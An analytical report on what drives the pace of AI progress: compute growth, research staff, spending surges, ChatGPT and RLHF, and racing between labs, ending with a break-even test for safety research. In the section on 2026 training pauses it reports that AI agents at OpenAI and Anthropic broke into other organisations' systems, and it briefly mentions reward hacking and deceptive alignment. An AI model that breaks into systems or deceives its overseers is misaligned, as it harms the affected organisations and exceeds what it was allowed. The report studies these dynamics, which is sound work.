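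These findings are compatible with Barnett's. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight chips, far less powerful than the eight H100s in his example. A poorer field could still have invented the transformer but would have gained less from it, because nobody could have afforded to train very large models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another possibility, that researchers looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute. With less compute, they might have found different algorithms that work better on small models.

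Slower compute growth therefore has quite different effects depending on how algorithms improve. This table shows what happens if compute growth halves and staff growth doesn't change.

| How algorithms improve | Slowdown in the growth of task length |
|---|---|
| Through experimental compute alone | 50% |
| Through compute and staff, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year | about 45% |
| Through compute and staff, with staff growing as fast as compute used to | 34% |
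| At the same rate whatever happens to compute | 26% |

The first two figures come from Whitfill and colleagues, and the others follow from the same equations. Including staff in the model makes little difference in the second row, even though staff matter twice as much as compute for improving algorithms in that version, because OpenAI's staff had been growing much more slowly than its compute.

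### Forecasts for a slowdown

For their forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections from 2025, in which its compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI systems would first complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. They would reach 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend.

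Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would come one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would come four years late. The delays would also be longer if γ falls as models get larger, for which the test on the two families gave weak evidence. The milestone for one-week tasks would then come seven years late instead of two.

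Both inputs to these forecasts are now out of date. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues (some at OpenAI and Anthropic), reports that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, instead of every seven. On that trend, by mid-2028 AI systems would complete tasks that take people several months. They would complete one-month tasks before OpenAI's planned slowdown had much effect, so the slowdown would delay only harder milestones.

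The faster trend is also a problem for the model. In the original data, OpenAI's compute and task length grew at nearly the same rate. If they still do, OpenAI's compute must also have begun to double every three months, or grow 16-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. One company could expand faster than that for a time, and there is too little public data on training compute since 2024 to check. But it seems more likely that something other than the amount of compute sped up progress, such as the new training methods that arrived in 2024.

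OpenAI also made its projections before the big technology firms raised their spending plans for 2026. More spending now could bring milestones forward, but growth could still slow if spending doesn't keep rising. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies may sharply reduce their investment if it doesn't generate revenue, which would slow the fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

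If disappointing progress helps cause a cut in AI spending, it is hard to tell how much the cut itself slows progress. Some models include this effect of progress on spending. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, has an option in which investors are unsure how much compute it takes to automate work and adjust their spending as they find out.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

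A company short of chips could hire more researchers instead. This would help if the researchers could reduce the amount of compute needed, for instance by designing smaller experiments or choosing more carefully which ones to run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, it is the percentage by which firms increase compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. A value above 1 means that one input can largely replace the other, and a value of zero means that adding more of one doesn't help without more of the other.

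Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate was 2.58. But experiments on the largest models need more compute as those models grow. When Whitfill and Wu replaced total compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is close enough to zero to be statistical error.

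The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, and neither is reliable. Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave similar results, but calculating compute prices differently reduced the first estimate to 0.89, just below 1. They also assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu concede that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much over time.

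How much this uncertainty matters depends on the size of a hiring surge. Suppose compute and researchers are equally important at first, and a company hires more people without buying more chips.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Extra research effort if staff double | Extra research effort if staff rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% |
| 2.58 | 47% | 361% |

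Unless σ is very close to zero, its value makes little difference when staff double, but it makes a large difference when staff rise tenfold. It makes no difference if staff and compute grow in proportion, because doubling both doubles research effort in every row. The effect of a normal hiring surge that comes with more chips therefore depends little on σ. The value of σ matters much more if AI systems start doing the work of researchers, because companies could increase the number of these systems very quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of expert researchers.

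### AI that speeds up its own research

Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this feedback by multiplying three numbers:

strength = returns to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the strength is above 1, progress speeds up even when the number of people and chips stays the same, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

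The returns to research, r, are about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input have each roughly tripled every year. The economists estimated the effect of better algorithms by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Multiplying training compute by 2.72 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) raised the index by about 6.5 points, and they assume that the same proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency would raise it equally. The feedback therefore reaches a strength of 1 when each extra point raises research productivity by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

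The estimate of the current value compares two models from Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. The feedback would then have a strength of about 0.56.

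The gap between 9% and 15% is less secure than it looks, because plausible changes to the inputs can close it.

| Assumptions | Gain needed per point | Current gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 15% | 9% |
| AI has only doubled productivity | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |

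Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising. They also cite the tenfold rate in the last row, which is an estimate for training methods as a whole. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

Feedback makes an early inflow more valuable. Suppose an inflow permanently raises research input by 10%. If r is 1, this would eventually make algorithms about 10% better before feedback. At a feedback strength of 0.56, that improvement leads to another 5.6%, then another 3.1%, and so on, for a total of about 23%. At a strength of 0.9, the total would be about 100%, and at 1 or more it would grow without limit.

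The lead in months doesn't grow in the same way if AI only makes each researcher and chip more productive, because feedback also speeds up the progress that would have happened without the inflow. But each month of lead represents more progress. If AI were improving ten times as fast, a lead of 2.5 months would equal about two years of progress at today's pace.

Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They start from the current pace, at which better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Under full automation, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of automated researchers, so with their average estimates of λ (1.40) and β (1.01), each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast. The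 calculation leaves out shortages of chips and data. The estimates of λ and β also come from years when compute was growing fast, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to better software may therefore have come from more compute.

Feedback from progress to funding can lengthen the lead itself. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), automation raises economic output, which pays for more research. An early inflow could likewise produce better products, which would attract more investment. Some of the later growth in research input would then result from earlier progress, and the time-shift formula should include only the growth that has other causes. If half of the growth in input (measured in logarithms) were a response to earlier progress, the eventual lead from an inflow would be twice as long.

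### From doubled spending to months gained

Suppose spending on AI research unexpectedly doubles and stays at twice the level it would otherwise have had. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, research input rises by 26%. If input would otherwise have tripled every year, then

time shift = ln(1.26) ÷ ln(3) = 0.21 years, or about 2.5 months

The lead in reaching milestones builds up gradually to 2.5 months. After one year, it is 1.7 months if λ is 1 and 1.1 months if λ is 0.5. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, assumes a λ of 0.5, so four times the research compute only doubles the pace. The lead would build up faster in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, where compute is the research input and is also used directly to train better systems. About half of the 2.5 months would come as soon as developers had trained a system with the extra compute.

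Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Change to the example | Eventual lead |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 months |
| Research spending rises by 50% instead of doubling | 1.5 months |
| Supply elasticity is 0.2 | 1.3 months |
| Supply elasticity is 2 | 5.0 months |
| No limit on supply | 7.6 months |
| Input would otherwise have doubled every year | 4.0 months |
| Input would otherwise have grown by 20% a year | 15 months |
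| Half of the growth in input is a response to earlier progress | 5.0 months |

If spending doubles for one year and then returns to its old path, the field is 1.7 months ahead when the surge ends (with λ at 1) and 0.6 months ahead a year later.

The supply elasticity of 0.5 is probably too low for anything but a sudden surge. If it also applied to ordinary growth, spending would have to rise 27-fold a year to triple research input, and AI spending has grown much more slowly than that. Chips improve every year, and suppliers can prepare for growth they expect. Suppliers would probably also catch up with an unexpected doubling of spending, which would raise the lead from 2.5 months towards 7.6.

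The largest uncertainty is how fast research input would have grown without the boom. Input has roughly tripled each year during the boom, so the 2.5-month estimate is the effect of another doubling of spending on top of it, not the effect of the boom itself. If input grew by 20% a year and supply were unlimited, doubling spending would bring milestones forward by 3.8 years.

### The 2026 training pauses

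In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training shortly after finding that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company was preparing to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

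The timing of these pauses was related to AI progress, since the agents could break in only because they had become so capable. The pauses are therefore imperfect natural experiments, even though neither company stopped because AI had become less promising.

Losing two weeks of progress would also have too small an effect to measure. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three months, the loss would make those tasks about 10% shorter. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has recently risen by about 15 points a year, the loss would be about 0.6 points, less than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

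The pauses didn't take people or chips away from the companies either. Staff could do other research, and a postponed training run could use algorithms they had improved in the meantime. The companies were also adding safeguards and changing their release plans. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, covering its most capable models. OpenAI then shelved a release planned for October. Public test scores may level off after such a decision even if research inside the company continues.

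The companies could learn more by running their own experiments. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute, though they admit this would be expensive. Varying how much AI labour each team gets would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would only be guesses, but managers regularly decide whether a project needs another researcher or more chips.

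## What one company, product or method adds to the pace of AI

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, people arguing on the forum LessWrong tried to estimate how much ChatGPT and one training method had each sped up AI. The two main participants disagreed about almost every step, but one eventually estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI by one to four weeks, and the other estimated two to four months. The speedups claimed for whole companies are larger, and they depend on how rivals respond to one another.

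### A training method with substitutes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between a model's answers, and developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* describes RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

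Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping to make AI systems behave as people want. Critics said he had also made them more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he replied that RLHF had close substitutes. Developers could train models to imitate good answers, which he thought worked nearly as well, or fix the obvious problems in cruder ways. He added that as RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it for commercial reasons.

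Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The last two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

In a reply to the post, Oliver Habryka argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon, because only Anthropic had set up its own version and much of Anthropic's staff came from OpenAI. Habryka put the time between the two models at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

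One way to estimate how much a company sped up a discovery is to see how soon a second team makes the same discovery, but this works only if the second team is independent. Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, later moved to DeepMind, so a DeepMind version of that work wouldn't have been independent of OpenAI's.

Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison between RLHF and its nearest substitute, which is training a model to imitate answers that people rated highly. OpenAI used the substitute for text-davinci-002 and RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out just before ChatGPT. Christiano thought text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. Both models learned from human ratings, so the comparison tests only the reinforcement learning step, and OpenAI may also have trained them on different data.

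InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that used RLHF, is evidence for a larger effect. According to *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, it performed as well as a model with about 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Matching a model that much larger matters commercially, but we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the human ratings OpenAI had collected.

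Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, provides further but weak evidence about RLHF. In February 2023, it became hostile towards some users. Habryka considered it commercially unviable and, relying on another commenter's guess, thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Someone else in the discussion thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney also searched the web, which gave users more ways to provoke it.

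### Turning $10 billion into weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, mainly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first called this estimate unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He argued that people would have noticed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

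Asked to justify his figure, Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion. He thought it could vary by about half from year to year, and that the success of products explained half of this variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for only 8–20% of that to be worth $10 billion.

An extra $10 billion raises such a large total by 2–5%, a figure Christiano could accept. He guessed that this rise would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He guessed one to four weeks for the whole ChatGPT release.

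The time-shift formula, ln(k)/g_R, gives similar answers. If research input would otherwise have tripled every year, a permanent rise of 2% saves 0.9 weeks and a rise of 5% saves 2.3 weeks. If the rise lasts only one year (with λ at 1), the field is 0.6–1.6 weeks ahead at the end of that year and 0.2–0.5 weeks ahead a year later. The agreement shows that Christiano's conversion from money to time was reasonable, but it doesn't confirm the guesses, because both calculations start from the same uncertain $10 billion.

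| Assumption | Eventual lead |
|---|---|
| Input rises by 2–5% and would otherwise have tripled every year | 0.9–2.3 weeks |
| Same, but higher prices absorb two-thirds of the money | 0.3–0.8 weeks |
| Same as the first row, but input would otherwise have doubled every year | 1.5–3.7 weeks |
| Same as the first row, but total investment was only $100 billion | 4.5 weeks |
| Same as the first row, but each extra dollar counts three to five times | 3–11 weeks |

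The last row reflects Habryka's view that the money ChatGPT attracted did three to five times as much to speed up powerful AI as other AI investment, because more of it went directly towards that goal. Much AI investment pays for applications that do little for the most advanced systems. A multiplier is a sensible way to allow for this, but Habryka admitted being very uncertain about its size.

His own estimate was 8–16 weeks, and the extra money alone doesn't explain the upper part of that range. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

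Christiano's point about GPT-4 suggests a rough upper limit on how much ChatGPT sped up AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have started the same boom, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by about 15 weeks and later milestones by at most that much. The effect on later milestones would be smaller, because the leading companies already had money and would have continued their research in the meantime. But the limit fails if, without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have attracted less attention or OpenAI would have released it later.

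### Racing between companies

Later in 2023, a commenter on another forum post guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months. The commenter argued that without Anthropic, OpenAI would have been under less pressure and would probably have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later.

In the same model, a lead of three to five months requires a permanent 32–58% rise in all research inputs. To account for the whole rise itself, Anthropic would have had to provide between a quarter and more than a third of the field's total inputs. Even that share assumes that its staff and investors would otherwise have contributed nothing to AI, but its founders came from OpenAI and could have stayed there. Anthropic's own research was therefore too small a part of the field in 2023 to explain the guess, and most of the effect would have to come from its rivals' reactions.

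Those reactions can make a company release a product earlier without speeding up research. Suppose a company usually tests a finished model for six months, but a new rival leads it to test for only two. Its products then reach the public four months earlier for as long as the pressure lasts. The company finishes its next model sooner only if the earlier release brings in money, users or staff that help to build it.

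The post's author made a similar objection, that releasing a product some months early is very different from bringing powerful AI forward by as many months. The commenter replied that early releases attract investment and talent and increase demand for chips, so the final gain could be larger than the initial one. But if each of these things just happens three months earlier, the whole process runs only three months ahead. The lead grows only if the early release causes spending that would otherwise have happened much later or never.

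Rivals' spending can provide that extra push. Suppose a new company directly adds 5% to the field's research input, and every extra dollar of research by one company leads others to add 50 cents. Those 50 cents lead to another 25, and so on:

total rise = direct rise ÷ (1 − response) = 5% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 10%

This doubles the eventual lead from 2.3 weeks to 4.5. For a rise of 32–58%, each dollar spent would have to prompt another 84–91 cents of spending. Racing could therefore account for the commenter's guess, but only if companies responded very strongly to one another.

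There is some evidence that a rival's product can strongly affect a large company's plans. The journalist Karen Hao reports that after GPT-3's release, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders agreed only after ChatGPT alarmed them. But this episode concerns OpenAI, not Anthropic, and if ChatGPT had not been released, GPT-4 might have had the same effect a few months later.

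Competition can also slow research down. Companies that keep their methods secret repeat one another's experiments, and a company that rushes to release a product may take researchers away from longer projects. The protein researchers who raced one another finished sooner but did lower-quality work.

Company records could show how much racing matters. After a rival's surprise launch, researchers could compare the budgets and release dates a company had planned just before the launch with those it adopted just after. They would need to follow the company for a year or more, because an earlier release might be followed by a longer wait for the next one. Researchers could also compare progress in coding, where Anthropic competes strongly, with progress in image generation, where it doesn't. But Anthropic may have chosen coding because AI coding was about to improve quickly, so this comparison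 would face the selection problem.

A company's effect also changes as the field grows. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a later forum post, answers "at least a little". It argues that Anthropic's founding probably sped up AI significantly, but that several other companies would now keep racing without it. Anthropic could still matter as one of OpenAI's few close competitors.

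The largest claims are about OpenAI. One critic guesses that a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later without the company, because neither Google nor Chinese companies were willing to spend as much on language models. In a field whose inputs triple every year, a two-year lead would require nine times the input. But this calculation can badly underestimate the effect of pursuing an approach that others neglect.

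Delaying ChatGPT by a few years, however, wouldn't have delayed every later system by the same amount. Chips would have kept improving, so companies that started late could have caught up faster. Christiano expected this catch-up to cancel part of any slowdown, but worried that it would also make progress more abrupt.

### Who would have taken the job

Replaceability is the extent to which somebody else would have done the same work. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon whose operations save 100 lives. If another surgeon would have taken the job, the first one really saves fewer than 100 lives, though nobody knows how many fewer.

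For an AI researcher, the effect on the field is

effect = (hire's output − runner-up's output in the same job) + runner-up's AI work elsewhere − AI work the hire would otherwise have done

The last two terms are easy to forget. Suppose the hire would produce 10 units of AI research a year in the job and the runner-up would produce 8.

| What the runner-up does instead | What the hire would otherwise have done | Effect on the field |
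|---|---|---|
| Leaves AI | Worked outside AI | 2 |
| Produces 7 units at another AI company | Worked outside AI | 9 |
| Produces 7 units at another AI company | Produced 9 units at another AI company | 0 |
| No suitable runner-up exists | Worked outside AI | 10 |

So the same hire can add almost everything or nothing. The second row also assumes that the runner-up doesn't displace anyone else. If the next company has a fixed number of posts, the runner-up displaces a third person, who may displace a fourth. The chain ends when somebody leaves the field or takes a post that would have stayed empty.

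Some employers don't have a fixed number of jobs to fill. *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes the trading firm Jane Street as hiring every qualified person it can find, so one more recruit displaces nobody. A fast-growing AI company may hire the most skilled researchers in nearly the same way, though those researchers still compete with one another for chips.

80,000 Hours adds that top candidates are often much better than the next best, and that employers sometimes can't fill a post at all. It had earlier suggested that a person's direct effect was typically near zero, and later apologised for oversimplifying. Even if somebody else would have done half of a researcher's work, the other half can still do a lot of good or harm.

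The same reasoning applies to methods. The effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on the pace of AI depends on how much better it was than the best available substitute and how long someone else would have taken to develop it. Christiano thought RLHF was only slightly better and that someone else would have developed it soon, but Habryka disagreed on both points.

### Why separate effects don't add up

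Christiano initially objected to the $10 billion figure because too many other things could also explain AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer, Microsoft's willingness to invest and several decisions at Google. He thought that if each had as large an effect as Habryka claimed for ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the variation in investment they were supposed to explain.

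He later corrected himself, because the variances of independent causes add up, not their effects. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely a quantity varies. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². Those shifts total $1,000 billion, but they mostly cancel out because some raise investment and others lower it. A $10 billion effect is therefore less extraordinary than it first seemed.

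Causes that depend on one another create a different problem. One commenter gave the example of two founders who would never have started their company alone. Without either of them, the whole company disappears, so their separate effects add up to twice its value. When either of two causes would have been enough, their separate effects add up to too little, because removing just one changes nothing.

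| How the two causes work | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Each adds half | $5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Either is enough | $0 | $0 | $10 billion |

RLHF and the simple chat window may belong in the first row. If ChatGPT needed both to succeed, Habryka could be right to credit RLHF with most of ChatGPT's effect, and other commenters could also be right to credit the chat window. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may be closer to the last row, because either might have started the boom on its own. Two competing AI companies could also belong there, if either would have caused the same acceleration without the other.

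### What later spending can settle

In 2023 the five big technology firms spent $150 billion on buildings and equipment, not all of it for AI. Even with salaries and investment in start-ups added, Habryka's upper guess of $500 billion for all AI investment that year looks too high. Another commenter had already called his numbers inflated and guessed that the major companies would together invest about $50 billion. A lower total makes ChatGPT's $10 billion a larger share. If total AI investment was $100 billion, the eventual lead would be 4.5 weeks instead of 0.9–2.3.

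The firms' total spending dipped in 2023, so ChatGPT didn't cause an immediate jump in the total, though companies may have moved money to AI from other projects. Spending then rose sharply, to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025.

Those increases are far larger than $10 billion, but they don't prove that Habryka's estimate was too low. If the boom had started three months later and then followed the same path, the five firms would have spent about $47 billion less in 2025. That $47 billion would be ChatGPT's effect that year if it brought the boom forward by three months, but the effect would be zero if another product would have started the boom at the same time. The actual spending is consistent with either case. Christiano suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward and by how long, which avoids treating money that would soon have arrived anyway as entirely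 new.

Budgets that companies approved in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, would be more informative than later totals. Comparing them with the revised budgets of early 2023 would show how strongly companies reacted in the first few months. It still wouldn't show whether, without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have led to the same revisions in the spring.

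## Weighing faster AI against the safety research it pays for

More money makes powerful AI systems arrive sooner, but it also pays for some of the research meant to make them safe. A short calculation shows how much safety research has to grow to make up for the lost time. The calculation is harder to apply, because people disagree about how much of that growth the money caused and whether researchers can use the extra research before dangerous systems arrive.

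### A break-even test

Suppose dangerous AI systems would arrive in T years, and an inflow brings them forward by Δ years. Safety researchers then have T − Δ years left. If the inflow also raises their research input by a share s for all of that time, they get more done before the danger arrives only if

(1 + s)^λ × (T − Δ) > T

As before, λ measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, T is five years and Δ is one year, safety research has to grow by more than 25%, because 5/4 is 1.25. If λ is 0.5, so that doubling the effort yields only 1.41 times the progress, safety research has to grow by more than 56%.

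| Years left without the inflow | Time shift | Growth needed if λ = 1 | Growth needed if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 months | 4% | 9% |
| 5 | 1 year | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 2.5 months | 12% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 year | 100% | 300% |

These figures assume that safety research would otherwise have stayed the same size. If it was going to grow, the inflow removes the last year, which would have been the most productive. With growth of 40% a year, roughly the recent rate by one count, the requirements in the second row rise to 54% and 89%. Even in the simplest case, the requirement rises from 25% to 33% if new recruits need a year of training.

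The test compares amounts of research but doesn't show how much is enough. If making AI safe takes thirty years of work at today's pace, an inflow can pass the test easily and still leave the problem unsolved.

### Safety research that would have happened anyway

Only additional safety research counts towards s, so a researcher whom an AI company hires away from similar work at a university adds little.

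Higher pay reduces the gain further. At the illustrative supply elasticity of 0.5 used earlier, spending on safety research would have to almost double to produce 25% more of it, and nearly quadruple to produce 56% more. An inflow can even reduce independent safety research while the companies' own safety teams grow, since both need the same people and chips.

### Research that needs time, and research that needs better models

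Some safety work can't be sped up by adding people. Governments need time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and a study of how people come to rely on AI over three years can't finish sooner. If such a project needs four and a half years and the inflow of money and talent cuts the time available to four, extra staff can't finish it in time, even if the total amount of safety research passes the test.

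Other safety work can't start until AI systems are advanced enough to study. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most effective safety work will come from people working with systems much closer to posing a risk. Researchers can observe real cases of reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and deceptive alignment (behaving well in training while pursuing some other goal) in those systems. Similarly, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models for such dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria (*We Must Pace the Frontier*).

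If they are right, the important period is between the first models worth studying and the first dangerous ones. An inflow of money or talent may or may not shorten it.

| Scenario | Models worth studying | Dangerous models | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inflow | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| Everything arrives a year sooner | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Progress is twice as fast from today | Year 1.5 | Year 2.5 | 1 year |
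| Progress is twice as fast from year 3 | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 year |

In the second row, the inflow doesn't reduce the useful time, so any additional safety research is a gain. In the last two rows, safety research would have to double to make up for the lost time, or quadruple if λ is 0.5.

This is also why Christiano expected AI progress to catch up later, cancelling most of the benefit of slowing it down early. He would rather the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company that spends $1 billion can find ten times as much money fairly quickly. The final period before dangerous systems could then be very short.

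The argument reverses once the useful models exist. Amodei now calls current models an almost endless source of insight, and he thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it helps build its successors. If both are true, the window has opened and is getting shorter, and an inflow that brings AI forward by a given amount of time prevents more safety research in 2026 than it would have in 2018.

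### How much safety research there is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical safety. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. The total grew by 175% in three years, or 40% a year, while the five big technology firms' capital spending grew by 146%.

The author built the estimate by listing organisations and judging how many people at each worked on safety. The estimate is probably too low, since readers named organisations the search had missed. It also depends on what counts as safety research, which is especially unclear inside AI companies, where the same team may make a model both more honest and more pleasant to use.

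Anthropic's latest changes show how much the definition matters. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others at the end of November 2026. A hundred people would equal a sixth of the technical field in the 2025 count. But their projects include security and monitoring as well as alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Fixing security flaws in the company's network makes a dangerous model harder to steal, but it may add nothing to anyone's understanding of how to make a model safe.

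Spending is harder to measure than staff, because safety researchers use the same chips and software as their colleagues. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining AI's risks, but that phrase is too vague to turn into a number. As a rough guide, if each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $550 million, less than 0.1% of the $755 billion that the June forecasts gave for the five firms' capital spending in 2026. This estimate excludes the safety researchers' computing, which could cost more than their salaries.

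The count allows a rough use of the break-even test. Suppose the boom brought dangerous AI forward from five years away to four, and λ is 0.5. The 600 technical researchers make up for the lost year only if there would have been fewer than 384 without the boom. The boom must then account for more than 216 of the 300 added since 2022. With λ at 1, it must account for more than 120. Some people surely joined because ChatGPT made the subject seem urgent, but others were already worried and would have come anyway. If the whole boom brought AI forward by more than a year, which the earlier trend comparisons allow, the required number is higher.

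### Where the two kinds of research overlap

The test treats safety research and capability research as separate, but some work is both. In 2024 Ren and colleagues compared dozens of language models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only made its models more capable.

When safety scores rise with general ability, the safety gain can still be real, because a more capable model may give fewer false answers. But the part of the gain that comes from general ability would have happened without safety research. Suppose a new model scores 75 on a safety benchmark where its predecessor scored 60, and models of its general ability usually score 72. We can credit safety research with 3 of the 15 points.

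Safety research can also speed up capability. Critics said reinforcement learning from human feedback did this by helping to make ChatGPT a success. Christiano replied that such side effects should usually be small, because few people work on safety, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and capability research already has diminishing returns. The time-shift formula gives a rough size for the effect in a hypothetical field with 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a safety researcher advances capability a tenth as much as a capability researcher does, the safety researchers add 1% to capability research. When research input triples every year, that brings milestones forward by about three days. If safety researchers advanced capability as much as capability researchers do, the shift would be about a month. These averages are a poor guide to the effect of any single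 method, though, and a few exceptional methods could account for most of the harm.

Better AI may also do safety research itself. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents had mitigated ten alignment failures. If agents can do this work reliably, an inflow that improves the agents makes every safety researcher more productive, so s in the break-even test could be much larger than the growth in staff.

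However, the ten failures were already known. Finding a failure that nobody has noticed, or one that a model is hiding, is likely to be harder to automate. The same agents also speed up capability research, so faster AI helps only if it speeds up safety research more. If the agents double the pace of both, safety researchers still get the same amount done before the danger arrives, but in half the time, which hurts projects that need years to run.

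### The case for working at the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the case for a safety-minded company that builds the most advanced systems itself. Several organisations can build powerful AI, so one company's refusal won't prevent it. The danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and protect their systems. A careful company can publish its safety methods for others to use, and it can put pressure on its rivals by winning the people and customers they want. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

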